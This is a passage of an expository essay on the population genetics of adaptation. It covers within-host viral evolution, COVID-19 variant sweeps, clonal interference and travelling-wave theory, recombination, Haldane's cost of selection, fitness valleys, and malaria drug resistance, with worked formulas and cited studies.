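Infections in people with weakened immune systems, however, can last for months. Rodríguez-Horta and colleagues simulate such infections with an average of 150 days before transmission. That allows about 300 viral cycles, enough for a strongly favoured mutation to spread through the virus population inside one person, who can then pass it on. In their simulations, these infections sometimes released variants with many new mutations. Counting only transmissions between people as generations would miss nearly all of this adaptation.

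A variant that spreads well within one patient may not spread well between patients. Rodríguez-Horta and colleagues assume for simplicity that it will, but they point out that some HIV mutations that help the virus evade one patient's immune system harm it in the next patient, where they tend to revert.

### More generations, more mutations

Generation time also affects how long a useful variant takes to appear. If the mutation rate per generation is fixed, organisms with shorter generations acquire more mutations per year. Patout, Forien and colleagues call this the generation-time effect in *The emergence of a birth-dependent mutation rate in asexuals* (2021). At one mutation per thousand genomes copied, a line of *E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes would go through about 26,000 generations in a year and gain about 26 mutations. If it divided every 15 hours, it would gain about 0.6.

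Gibson and colleagues used the effect in reverse to estimate how often bacteria divide in the wild, where division is hard to observe. They divided the rate at which a species gains mutations per year in nature by its mutation rate per generation in the laboratory. For *E. coli*, this gives about 570 generations a year, hence the 15 hours, though with a standard error of nearly eight hours. Their estimates for five species ranged from 1.1 hours for the cholera bacterium to 25 hours for *Salmonella*. Their estimate of 2.3 hours for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* agrees with an earlier study, which used a different method and estimated 1.9 to 2.4 hours in a cystic fibrosis patient.

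The method works only if bacteria mutate as often per generation in nature as in the laboratory. Gibson and colleagues think that wild bacteria probably mutate more, partly because stress raises the mutation rate, which would make the true generation times longer than their estimates. But selection against harmful mutations makes the estimates too long, by about 37 per cent according to their calculations.

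Mutations can also come from DNA damage while a cell is not dividing, rather than from copying errors. Patout and colleagues note that if mutations arise at a constant rate throughout an individual's life, faster reproduction does not bring more of them. The tuberculosis bacterium may be an example. It can lie dormant in a person for years, yet Gibson and colleagues cite studies in which it gained mutations about as fast in dormant infections as in active ones. In such cases, a long pause in reproduction would delay the spread of a useful variant without reducing the number of new mutations per year.

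Other bacteria survive harsh conditions as spores, which do not divide. In one large group, the Firmicutes, species that form spores evolve more slowly than relatives that do not. This suggests that copying DNA does cause many of their mutations, and that their generation time while growing is a poor guide to how fast they evolve over a year. Gibson and colleagues' figures average over such periods of rest and growth.

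### How fast Alpha, Delta and Omicron spread

Researchers could measure sweeps directly during the COVID-19 pandemic because laboratories sequenced the virus from so many patients. Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, analysed 281,178 viral genomes collected between September 2020 and June 2021, about 7 per cent of positive tests in the community. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the ratio of new to old types rises in a straight line whose slope is the growth advantage. Comparing variants in the same place and week removes much of the effect of lockdowns and weather, because these affect both variants.

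Vöhringer and colleagues estimated that Alpha grew by a factor of 1.52 relative to an earlier strain every 5.1 days, roughly one generation of infection. Delta then grew by a factor of 1.59 relative to Alpha. These advantages are about ten times the 5 per cent in the table of organisms, so the real sweeps took months instead of eight years. At Alpha's rate, the formula gives 24 weeks for a variant to go from one in 10,000 infections to 99 per cent of them. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* (Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues, 2022) reports that Alpha went from 0 to almost 100 per cent in England in 25 weeks.

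Grabowski, Kochańczyk and Lipniacki (2022), in *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron*, used one method for all three variants to measure how fast the ratio of new to old variant grew each week. The table gives their UK results alongside times for England. The times to a majority are approximate and start from each variant's first detection. Those for Alpha and Delta are based on the months given in *Spatial growth rate of emerging SARS-CoV-2 lineages in England, September 2020–December 2021*. The date when Omicron was nearly universal comes from Paton, Overton and Ward (2022), in *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England*.

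| Variant | Weekly growth relative to its predecessor | First detected in England | Time to a majority | Nearly universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2.7-fold | September 2020 | About 12 weeks | March 2021 |
| Delta | 3.2-fold | March 2021 | About 9 weeks | 98 per cent on 26 June 2021 |
| Omicron | 8.1-fold | 27 November 2021 | About 3 weeks | 98 per cent by 1 January 2022 |

The order was the same elsewhere. In New York State, Grabowski and colleagues found weekly growth of 1.8, 2.5 and 7.7. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Major Genetic Lineages in Moscow* reports that Delta took 75 days to pass 50 per cent and Omicron 38.

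The sizes of the advantages are less certain than their order. Vöhringer and colleagues' figures for Alpha and Delta amount to 1.8-fold and 1.9-fold a week, well below those of Grabowski and colleagues, who chose the four weeks of fastest growth. Estimates also depend on the baseline. *Inferring variant-specific effective reproduction numbers from combined case and sequencing data* (Figgins and Bedford, 2026) estimated that in 34 US states, each Delta infection caused 1.6 to 2.0 times as many new infections as older viruses did, and each Omicron infection 2.0 to 4.4 times as many. Those older viruses were mostly ones that Alpha and Delta had displaced elsewhere, so the figure for Omicron is not its advantage over Delta.

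Generation time adds further uncertainty, because a variant can spread faster than another either by infecting more people or by infecting the same number sooner. Blanquart and colleagues estimate that a Delta infection caused 140 per cent more new infections than an Alpha infection, if both had a generation time of 6.5 days. If Delta's generation time were two days shorter, the same data would imply only 77 per cent more. Their data suggest that the two variants had about the same generation time, but the estimate for Delta has a wide margin of error.

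A shorter generation time gives a variant an advantage only while the epidemic is growing, because the variant fits more rounds of growth into a month. When the epidemic is shrinking, each round is smaller than the last, so the same variant declines faster. Blanquart and colleagues show that a variant could therefore rise while restrictions are loose and fall back when they tighten, without further mutation.

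Omicron's advantage also depended on its surroundings. Grabowski and colleagues compared two models of its spread. In one, Omicron was four times as transmissible as Delta. In the other, it was only as transmissible as Delta but evaded immunity, so four times as many people were susceptible to it. The early growth was almost identical, but daily infections peaked at under 1 per cent of the population in the first model and over 3 per cent in the second. The speed of a sweep is therefore a poor guide to how large the epidemic will be.

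Paton and colleagues found that Omicron's growth advantage over Delta in England roughly halved around 14 December 2021. The drop happened in every region at the same time, even though Omicron accounted for 78 per cent of cases in London and only 23 per cent in the North East. The researchers think people may have changed their behaviour in response to public health messages or policies. Omicron still replaced Delta almost completely within about five weeks of its first detection in England.

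### Harm before the sweep is complete

A variant's harm depends on how many people it infects, and its share of infections can be a poor guide to that number. England's winter wave peaked at 72,088 reported cases a day on 29 December 2020. Alpha became the majority variant that month and accounted for nearly all infections about two months after the peak.

The early growth was also easy to miss. During England's lockdown in November 2020, total cases fell, but Vöhringer and colleagues found that Alpha was growing in 78 per cent of local areas while the older strains declined. The restrictions were strong enough to stop the older strains but not Alpha. Figgins and Bedford found that Delta was also growing rapidly in the United States in May 2021, before total case counts showed it. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that Omicron probably began spreading in South Africa around 11 October 2021,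 about three weeks before anyone collected the first known sample.

The full sweep time therefore overstates how long people have to respond. In the example with a million individuals and a 5 per cent advantage, the variant reaches 1 per cent a third of the way through the sweep. It then has 10,000 carriers and will be the majority after another 92 generations. If the carriers are infected people, many may already be seriously ill when the variant reaches 1 per cent.

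## Why larger populations bring diminishing returns

Doubling a population halves the wait for a useful mutation, but a population a thousand times larger adapts less than a thousand times as fast. This is because a useful mutation needs many generations to spread, and in a large population many others arise in the meantime. In organisms that reproduce without sex, these mutations compete and most disappear, a process biologists call clonal interference.

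### How useful mutations get in each other's way

A population of a million asexual cells (*N*) might have a beneficial mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, with each such mutation giving a 1 per cent advantage (*s*). Neher (2013), in *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, cites estimates close to these for *E. coli*. Ten beneficial mutations would then arise every generation. Desai and Fisher model such populations in *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection*. In the model, a mutation establishes with probability *s* rather than 2*s*, because the number of offspring varies more than in the Poisson case. One mutation in 100 therefore establishes, or one every ten generations. An established mutation needs about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to become common, which is 920 here, and about 90 others establish in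 that time.

Suppose that mutation A arises in one cell and mutation B in another. Without sex, no cell can inherit A from one parent and B from the other. Both lineages outgrow the original type, but as they become common they increasingly compete with each other. If B has the larger advantage, its lineage wins and A disappears. A can still win if a further mutation, C, arises in a cell that carries A and the combination beats B, in which case B disappears. Either way, the population loses a beneficial mutation unless it arises again in the winning lineage. R. A. Fisher and Hermann Muller pointed out this problem in the early 1930s.

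Interference hardly matters if each mutation finishes spreading before the next one establishes. This requires the mutation supply *NU* to be much smaller than 1/ln(*Ns*). With the figures above, interference begins to matter at about 20,000 cells. Each of Lenski's flasks produces about 8.5 beneficial mutations per generation, about 90 times the threshold for such a population.

Estimates of the threshold vary widely because beneficial mutation rates are hard to measure. Wilke (2004), in *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, used an estimate for *E. coli* of 6 beneficial mutations per 100 million cells, with an average advantage of 2.4 per cent. With those figures, interference becomes important at about 2 million cells. An earlier, lower estimate of the mutation rate put the threshold at 47 million. Laboratory cultures often exceed 2 million cells and sometimes exceed 47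 million.

### When the largest mutation wins

Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski published the first theory of interference between mutations of different sizes in 1998. They assumed that a mutation takes over only if no better one establishes while it is spreading. Wilke works out the consequences for an exponential distribution of advantages, in which small advantages are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the average advantage is *s̄*, a mutation with advantage *s* can expect to meet this many better rivals:

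*I* = 2*NU* ln *N* × (1 + *s̄*/*s*) × *e*^(−*s*/*s̄*)

The formula combines the length of the sweep, the number of new mutations among cells that do not yet carry the spreading one, and the probability that a new mutation is better than the spreading one and is not lost by chance while still rare. The result, *I*, is the expected number of such competing mutations, and the probability that there are none is *e*^(−*I*).

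In the population of a million, where beneficial mutations give an average advantage of 1 per cent, a mutation of average size would face about 200 better rivals and has practically no chance of avoiding them all. A mutation with a 5 per cent advantage would face about two on average, and has an 11 per cent chance of facing none. With an 8 per cent advantage, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Fewer than one in 100 new beneficial mutations gives an advantage as large as 5 per cent, so nearly all beneficial mutations are lost.

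A larger population adapts somewhat faster because it produces rarer and better mutations. By Wilke's formulas, increasing the population from a million to a billion raises the average advantage of the mutations that take over from about 6 per cent to 13.5 per cent. The number taking over in 1,000 generations rises only from 4.5 to 6.5. A thousandfold increase in population therefore makes adaptation about three times as fast.

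This result depends on how common very good mutations are. Wilke expects the speed to level off if there are none, and to rise faster than his formula predicts if they are more common than an exponential distribution implies. Nobody has measured the distribution well, although the exponential one has some theoretical support and fitted an experiment on *E. coli*.

Gerrish and Lenski's theory also leaves out second and third mutations that arise in a lineage before the first has finished spreading, because it treats each sweep as a contest between single mutations. Desai and Fisher argue that in populations large enough for this contest to matter, the extra mutations usually matter at least as much.

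### The travelling wave

To isolate the effect of multiple mutations, Desai and Fisher gave every beneficial mutation the same advantage, *s*. An individual's fitness then depends only on how many such mutations it carries. In a large population, most individuals carry close to the average number, while a few carry fewer and a few carry more. This bell-shaped distribution moves towards higher fitness over time while keeping roughly the same shape, so physicists call it a travelling wave.

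The fittest few individuals, at the front or "nose" of the wave, determine its speed. An average individual that gains a beneficial mutation is still less fit than those at the nose, and their descendants will eventually replace its own. Only mutations at or near the nose have much chance of lasting. If the population grows, nearly all the additional individuals are in the bulk of the wave, so nearly all their mutations are lost.

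The speed follows from two requirements. Let *q* be the number of mutations by which a newly established fittest class leads the average.

First, the nose has to produce new mutants. By the time the next class is forming, the average has moved up by one mutation, so the current fittest class leads by *q* − 1 and grows at a rate of about (*q* − 1)*s*. It starts with very few members and must grow until it is likely to produce a mutant that establishes. This takes about

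*τ* = ln(*s*/*U*)/[(*q* − 1)*s*] generations

Second, the rest of the population has to catch up. A newly established class has about 1/(*qs*) members, and it has to grow to a large share of *N* by the time the average reaches it, *q* steps later. Its growth rate falls from *qs* to zero over that period, so it averages half of *qs*. Working through the growth gives

*q* ≈ 2 ln(*Ns*)/ln(*s*/*U*)

The wave advances by *s* every *τ* generations. Combining the two results gives its speed, which is the rise in the logarithm of average fitness per generation:

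*v* ≈ *s*² [2 ln(*Ns*) − ln(*s*/*U*)]/ln²(*s*/*U*)

The formula assumes a population of constant size that reproduces without sex in an unchanging environment. It leaves out harmful mutations and assumes that beneficial ones never run out and that each multiplies fitness by the same factor, whichever others are present. Selection must be strong enough to overcome chance once a mutation is established (*Ns* much greater than 1), and beneficial mutations must be rare relative to their advantage (*U* much smaller than *s*). The derivation also requires *q* to be above about 2. A population that starts with no variation adapts more slowly until the wave has formed.

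### A thousand times the population, about twice the speed

With *s* = 0.01 and *U* = 10⁻⁵, ln(*s*/*U*) is 6.9. For a population of a million, ln(*Ns*) is 9.2, so

*v* ≈ 0.0001 × (18.4 − 6.9)/47.7 ≈ 0.000024 per generation

For a population of a billion, ln(*Ns*) is 16.1 and the speed is 0.000053, about 2.2 times the speed of the smaller population. After 1,000 generations, the larger population is 5.4 per cent fitter than it was at the start, and the smaller one is 2.4 per cent fitter.

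The table gives the average number of beneficial mutations that a population accumulates in 1,000 generations. The middle column assumes that mutations never interfere, so the number is proportional to population size. For the two smallest populations, the right-hand column uses a separate formula that Desai and Fisher derive for the transition between the two regimes.

| Population | Without interference | With interference |
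|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 5.3 |

Below about 10,000, population size affects the rate of adaptation nearly as much as the simple waiting-time formula implies. Above 100,000, every tenfold increase in size adds about one mutation per 1,000 generations to that rate. The lead of the fittest class grows from 2.7 mutations in the population of a million to 4.7 in the population of a billion, but that class is tiny in both, with about 37 members in the smaller population and 21 in the larger when it establishes.

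Generation time has a much larger effect. The formula gives a speed per generation, so halving the generation time doubles the speed per year, as long as *U* per generation stays the same. To double its speed by growing instead, a population of a million would have to reach about 316 million. A population of a billion would have to become more than 300,000 times larger. (The same would go for large numbers of AI copies, if they adapted in this way.)

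Doubling the advantage each mutation gives, *s*, from 1 to 2 per cent makes a population of a million adapt 3.5 times as fast, because each mutation raises fitness more and spreads faster.

Raising the mutation rate helps more than raising the population by the same factor. A tenfold increase in *U* makes the population of a million adapt about 2.7 times as fast, while a tenfold increase in *N* makes it adapt only 1.4 times as fast. The mutation supply *NU* alone therefore no longer predicts the speed. But a higher mutation rate also brings more harmful mutations, which the formula leaves out. Wilke's theory includes them and predicts that the speed peaks at some mutation rate and then falls. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* reports an experiment in which strains with mutation rates up to 100 times normal evolved for 3,000 generations, and the highest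 rates held adaptation back.

The formula does not cover some viruses, which mutate so often that *U* exceeds *s*. For these viruses, Neher gives a different formula, in which speed rises with only the cube root of the logarithm of population size.

### Testing the prediction

Arjan de Visser, Lenski and colleagues published an early test in 1999. As Wilke describes it, they let *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 generations at two population sizes and three mutation rates, each spanning about a hundredfold range. They calculated the speed of adaptation from the total gain in fitness. The speed changed very little, except in the comparison with the lowest mutation rate. It should have risen in proportion to both population size and mutation rate if useful mutations had spread independently. The populations with the largest supply of mutations gained almost nothing from the extra ones, as expected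 with strong interference.

But the results also looked as if adaptation speed had reached a hard limit, whereas Wilke's theory predicts that it keeps rising slowly with population size. He suggests that the large populations may have started to run out of good mutations. Their adaptation seems to have slowed considerably after about 500 generations, so an average over all 1,000 would understate how fast they could adapt while good mutations remained. After only 200 generations, the mutation rate made a large difference in the small populations but only a small one in the large ones, as the theory predicts. A large population may also find its best mutations early and then have less left to gain.

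Wilke also criticized the group for plotting speed against the mutation supply, which mixes the effect of population size with that of mutation rate. If the curve flattens on such a plot, harmful mutations at high mutation rates may be part of the reason. The experiment used only two population sizes, so nobody could separate the two effects afterwards. I think Wilke's first objection matters more, because it applies to any long experiment, however the results are plotted.

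Experiments on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, also leave open whether the speed of adaptation levels off in larger populations or keeps rising slowly. Miralles and colleagues (1999) found that a curve that levels off described the effect of population size better than a straight line did. Wilke points out that the measured speeds do not level off, and that a logarithmic curve might fit them as well. The larger populations also had more viruses in each cell, which could itself have slowed adaptation.

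Desai, Fisher and Murray (2007) tested the travelling-wave theory on budding yeast in *The speed of evolution and maintenance of variation in asexual populations*. They grew asexual populations at a range of sizes and mutation rates in a low-glucose medium. The theory predicts that the variation in fitness within a population and its speed of adaptation rise with the logarithms of population size and mutation rate, and the results agreed. The yeast adapted mainly by accumulating several mutations of moderate effect in the same lineage, which contradicts the assumption that mutations take over one at a time.

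According to Neher, which theory fits better depends on how common mutations with very large advantages are, so the yeast result does not settle the question for every organism. If such mutations are rarer than in an exponential distribution, populations adapt through many small steps and the travelling wave describes them well. If they are more common, single large mutations determine the outcome, as Gerrish and Lenski assumed. Real populations seem to fall between these cases. An influenza strain, for example, usually takes over because of a few mutations rather than one. Both theories predict that returns diminish as populations grow, so the choice between them has little effect on the main conclusion.

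### Is there a ceiling?

Theorists disagreed about whether the speed of adaptation has a limit, which matters for extremely large populations. Nick Barton and Jonathan Coe (2009) suggested that it approaches a fixed limit as population size increases, while Wilke, Desai and Fisher concluded that it keeps rising slowly.

Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson (2010), in *Asymptotic Behavior of the Rate of Adaptation*, studied a model in which all mutations, useful or harmful, have effects of the same size. They proved that if any fraction of mutations is beneficial, the speed of adaptation in large enough populations grows almost as fast as the logarithm of population size, and without bound. In their simulations, where between 0.2 and 4 per cent of mutations were beneficial, some small populations became less fit over time because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.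 The fewer beneficial mutations there were, the larger a population had to be to improve at all. Once a population is large enough to adapt, further growth has little effect on its speed.

Neher likewise concludes that neither theory has a hard speed limit, and adds that experiments can hardly distinguish such a limit from diminishing returns. This is because going from 100 million individuals to a billion raises the speed by only 22 per cent, as the table of mutations per 1,000 generations shows. Measuring so small a difference requires very precise experiments with populations of a size that few laboratories can manage.

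All of these results assume that beneficial mutations never run out and that later ones are as good as earlier ones. Real populations do worse. Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009) sequenced genomes from one of Lenski's bacterial populations over 40,000 generations. The genome changed at a nearly constant rate for the first 20,000 generations, and several lines of evidence indicated that almost all the changes were beneficial. Yet adaptation slowed sharply because later mutations increased fitness less than earlier ones.

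*Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* found a similar pattern in thousands of yeast strains as they adapted to arsenite, a poison. The study covered nearly all the strains that can survive the loss of a single gene. The least fit strains adapted much faster than the fittest, and initial fitness explained almost all the inherited differences in speed. One possible reason is that the parts of a cell limit one another. *Epistasis* gives the example of two enzymes that work in sequence. Improving the first speeds up growth only until the second becomes the bottleneck, after which further improvements to the first do almost nothing.

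*Speed of evolution in large asexual populations with diminishing returns* (Fumagalli, Osella and colleagues, 2012) added this effect to the travelling-wave model by making each successive mutation in a lineage worth less than the last, so the wave slows as it advances. In one version, the logarithm of fitness rises with a power of the number of mutations. If that power is one half, 100 mutations give only ten times the benefit of one. When the group fitted the model to two long experiments, the fits gave beneficial mutation rates within the range of earlier measurements, which suggests that the model is at least reasonable.

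This slowdown has different consequences from the one caused by interference. Interference reduces the benefit of a larger population at any given moment, whereas the falling value of successive mutations slows a population of any size as it becomes better adapted to its surroundings. A change in those surroundings can make large improvements available again. For example, a pathogen that meets a new drug may have several, even if its previous adaptation had almost stopped.

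A larger population may also end up less well adapted than a smaller one. In computer simulations, Handel and Rozen (2009, *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*) found that large populations improved faster but often got stuck at a combination of genes that no single available change could improve. Smaller populations took more random routes, and some reached better combinations.

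### What recombination changes

Sex reduces interference. If useful mutations A and B arise in different individuals, some of their descendants can inherit both, so neither has to disappear. This depends on recombination, in which matching chromosomes exchange segments before a parent passes them on. Without that exchange, mutations on the same chromosome would always be inherited together.

Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated how much interference remains. They measured distance along chromosomes in centimorgans. Two places on a chromosome are one centimorgan apart if recombination separates them about once in 100 generations. Let *d* be the number of beneficial mutations per centimorgan that would take over in each generation if none interfered. The actual number is then approximately

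*d*/(1 + 200*d*)

When *d* is small, interference hardly matters. As *d* increases, the predicted rate approaches one mutation per centimorgan every 200 generations. In simulations, the true rate can exceed this but grows very slowly beyond it.

The limit does not depend on how strong selection is, because two effects cancel. A mutation with a large advantage affects a longer stretch of the chromosome around it, since recombination has less time to separate it from its neighbours. But it spreads faster, so it interferes with other mutations for fewer generations. In large populations, the speed of adaptation therefore depends mainly on the amount of recombination, and only weakly on the mutation supply or the size of the advantages.

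Suppose the population of a million in the earlier example, with the same *U* and *s*, reproduces sexually every generation and has a single chromosome 100 centimorgans long. With Poisson numbers of offspring, 200 beneficial mutations would take over in 1,000 generations if none interfered with each other. Interference reduces this to about 143 according to Weissman and Barton's formula, compared with 2.4 in the asexual population. A sexual population of a billion would accumulate about 500, or slightly more, in the same time. Sex makes both populations adapt far faster, but a thousandfold increase in size still increases the speed only about 3.5-fold.

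Like the travelling-wave formula, this calculation leaves out harmful mutations and assumes that beneficial ones never run out. Weissman and Barton call their model a best case for adaptation.

Recombination can also separate a useful mutation from harmful ones nearby, a benefit their model omits. In *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, Gray and Goddard (2012) tested which benefit matters more. They compared yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex, in both stressful and comfortable conditions and at different mutation rates. The experiment lasted 300 generations of ordinary cell division, interrupted by 11 rounds of sex. They concluded that sex sped up adaptation by separating useful mutations from harmful ones. Even occasional sex can therefore help, which is relevant to disease because HIV and influenza also recombine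 some of the time, as Neher notes.

### Haldane's cost of selection

J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different kind of speed limit in 1957, which applies to sexual populations too. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one have to die or fail to reproduce. In a population with one copy of each gene, these selective deaths add up to about −ln(*p*₀) times the population size, where *p*₀ is the new variant's starting share (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025, *Substitution load revisited*). If that share is 1 in 10,000, the total is about nine times the population. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane used a cautious figure of 30 times. The total barely depends on the size of the variant's advantage, because a weaker advantage causes fewer deaths per generation over more generations.

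Haldane then assumed that selection could account for the deaths of at most about 10 per cent of the population each generation. At that rate, the deaths needed for one sweep would take 30/0.1 = 300 generations to accumulate. A species can have many sweeps under way at once, but on average it could complete only one every 300 generations.

The mathematician Warren Ewens gave the main reply. Haldane had calculated the strength of selection by comparing the average individual with an ideal one that carries every beneficial variant spreading at the time. When many variants are spreading at once, almost certainly no such individual exists. Ewens instead compared the average with the fittest individual likely to be alive. In a population of a million, if each variant gives a 1 per cent advantage and the same 10 per cent limit applies, this allows a sweep about every 20 generations.

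Part of Haldane's argument still holds, because parents can produce only so many offspring for selection to remove. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each derived a limit from this fact alone. If each adult produces *k* offspring that could survive without selection, sweeps must be at least −ln(*p*₀)/ln(*k*) generations apart on average. Haldane's 10 per cent corresponds to *k* = 1.1 and gives 97 generations, while *k* = 10 gives four.

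The limit therefore depends heavily on how many offspring a species can spare, and Haldane had little evidence for his figure of 10 per cent. Matheson and colleagues checked it against data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight environments. In every environment, selection accounted for much more than 10 per cent of deaths. The exact proportions may not apply in the wild, because the plants were not growing in natural conditions, but the results show that 10 per cent is not a general maximum. Haldane's limit is unlikely to hold back adaptation in microbes and insects, which can produce far more offspring than they need to replace themselves.

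## Adaptations that need several mutations

In the models of steady adaptation, every useful mutation helps on its own, so selection can spread these mutations one after another. But some adaptations need two or more mutations that are useless or harmful until they occur together. Biologists picture fitness as height in a landscape, and they call the variants with only some of the needed mutations a fitness valley, which a population must cross to reach a higher hill. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* gives cancers, microbes and pandemic waves as cases where such pairs of mutations have occurred.

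A fitness valley slows adaptation because selection does not help the first mutation spread, and the second mutation has to arise in one of its carriers. A beneficial mutation depends on luck only until it is common enough to be unlikely to die out, whereas a neutral one depends on luck however common it becomes, and selection keeps removing a harmful one.

Suppose each of two mutations arises once in 100 million cell divisions, and together they give a 1 per cent advantage. If both had to arise in the same division, a population of 10 million cells would produce the pair about once in a billion generations, and chance would then eliminate most of the double mutants. Real populations can produce the pair much sooner because carriers of the first mutation can survive for a while without any advantage.

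### The rate for two mutations

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how much this helps. In its model, the first mutation arises at rate *U*₁ and has no effect on fitness. The second arises at rate *U*₂, and together they give an advantage *s*. A new double mutant establishes with probability *s*, as in Desai and Fisher's model. The argument has five steps.

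1. The first mutation arises in *NU*₁ cells per generation, and each of these cells starts a lineage.
2. Most lineages die out within a few generations, but about one in *T* survives for *T* generations, and by then it has about *T* members.
3. About *T* members over about *T* generations give the second mutation roughly *T*² opportunities to arise.
4. Each opportunity produces an established double mutant with probability *U*₂*s*. A lineage is therefore likely to succeed once *T*² reaches 1/(*U*₂*s*), which means that *T* is about 1/√(*U*₂*s*).
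5. The fraction of lineages that last this long is 1/*T*, or √(*U*₂*s*).

Multiplying the number of new lineages by the fraction that succeed gives

rate ≈ *N* × *U*₁ × √(*U*₂ × *s*) per generation

A few lineages that happen to last unusually long produce most of the successes. A lineage that lasts ten times as long is ten times as rare, but it has 100 times as many chances to gain the next mutation.

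In the example, √(*U*₂*s*) is 1 in 100,000. The first mutation arises about once every ten generations in a population of 10 million, so a successful lineage starts about once in a million generations. A single mutation with the same rate and advantage would take about 1,000 generations. Needing a second mutation therefore makes the wait 1,000 times as long, far less than the factor of 100 million that multiplying the two mutation rates would give.

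The formula applies only if the population is much larger than 1/√(*U*₂*s*), which is 100,000 here. In a smaller population, the first mutation usually has to spread to every member by chance before the second one arises. A neutral mutation does this with probability 1/*N*, so the rate becomes *NU*₁ × 1/*N* = *U*₁, which doesn't depend on population size. The formula also requires *NU*₁ to be well below 1. In larger populations, many lineages with the first mutation exist at once, and the wait falls only with the square root of *N*.

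The intermediate also has to be very close to neutral. In the example, its disadvantage must be well below 0.002 per cent. With a larger disadvantage *δ*, a lineage almost never grows beyond about 1/*δ* members, and the rate falls to

*N* × *U*₁ × *U*₂ × *s*/*δ*

A 1 per cent disadvantage would lengthen the wait from a million generations to a billion, but the successful lineage would last only about 100 generations before producing the second mutation. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) likewise describes the crossing as very rare but fast in populations whose surroundings change periodically. Someone monitoring such a population would therefore be unlikely to notice the intermediate before the double mutant appeared.

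Weissman and colleagues checked their theory with 500 simulations for each set of conditions. Its predictions matched the simulations well, but were off by up to about 30 per cent where *NU*₁ was close to 1.

### Why large populations regain their advantage

The table gives the average number of generations before the first lasting copy of a useful variant arises, using the same mutation rates and advantage.

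| Population | One mutation | Two, with a neutral intermediate | Two, with an intermediate 1 per cent worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1.1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 10 | 40,000 | 10 million |

In the travelling-wave example, increasing the population from a million to a billion made steady adaptation only 2.2 times as fast. The same increase shortens the wait for a pair of mutations about 250-fold if the first mutation alone is neutral and 1,000-fold if it is harmful. A large asexual population already has more useful single mutations than it can use, but it may still lack a particular pair.

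These figures assume that no other useful mutation is spreading. In a quickly adapting population, clonal interference may eliminate a lineage with the first mutation before the second arises.

Needing more mutations slows adaptation less than one might expect, provided the intermediates are neutral. With the same figures, an adaptation that needs three mutations would take only about 32 times as long as one that needs two. But this would require a population much larger than 3 million and intermediates even closer to neutral.

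There are also far more possible pairs of mutations than single ones. Weissman and colleagues therefore think that a large population might often find a useful pair before a useful single mutation. They cite a study of influenza's surface protein in which this seems to have happened. How often it happens depends on what fraction of pairs are useful, which biologists know very little about.

### Resistance to two malaria drugs

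A single mutation can make *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, resistant to the drug atovaquone. Resistance to chloroquine, long a standard treatment, seems to need changes in more than one gene. Estimates from 2004 put the chance of new resistance at about 1 in 10¹² parasite multiplications for atovaquone and 1 in 10²⁰ for chloroquine.

An adult with parasites in 2 per cent of their red blood cells carries about 10¹² parasites. By these estimates, it would take an average of one such patient to produce atovaquone resistance and 100 million such patients to produce chloroquine resistance.

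Neither estimate is a simple mutation probability. The chloroquine estimate is based on the number of times resistance was known to have emerged (fewer than ten in 50 years) and the number of parasites in the world (below 10²⁰ a year). It therefore leaves out every resistant parasite that arose and died out unnoticed.

Many resistant mutants probably arose but failed to spread. In the laboratory, mutations arise much more often than 1 in 10¹². In a patient, a resistant parasite may grow less well than others when the drug is absent, and it also has to escape the immune system. Parasites do this by changing the proteins they display on infected blood cells, but only 2 to 3 per cent change in each two-day cycle, so a new mutant is unlikely to be among those that escape and multiply. Its descendants must then become numerous enough to infect a mosquito. The 100-million-fold difference between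 the drugs is therefore a difference in how often resistance succeeded, and nobody can attribute all of it to the extra mutations.

Some adaptations need several mutations but have no valley to cross. Resistance to pyrimethamine, another malaria drug, builds up through several mutations in one gene. Each makes the parasite less susceptible, so selection can favour every step. Parasites with three of these mutations have spread widely in South America, southern Africa and South-East Asia.

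Doctors can create a valley deliberately by combining drugs, as they do against HIV. If a parasite has a 1 in 10¹² chance of developing resistance to each of two drugs, and the two chances are independent, its chance of developing resistance to both is 1 in 10²⁴. With fewer than 10²⁰ parasites a year, double resistance would arise about once in 10,000 years. This works only if parasites are always exposed to both drugs together. When one drug stays in the blood for weeks after the other has gone, newly arrived parasites are exposed to it alone.

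### Fifteen years to use citrate

The *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks also needed more than one mutation to use the citrate there. The bacteria have a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for succinate, another food, but they normally use this gene only when there is no oxygen. In the one population that succeeded, a copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of *citT* next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. At first, these cells could use only a little citrate. A later mutation activated *dctA*, a gene for a protein that recovers the lost succinate. By 33,000 generations, cells with both changes could use all the citrate, and the population had grown several-fold.

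Blount, Borland and Lenski reported the result in 2008. They also restarted evolution from frozen samples of the same population, and citrate use evolved again only in samples from 20,000 generations or later. They concluded that earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

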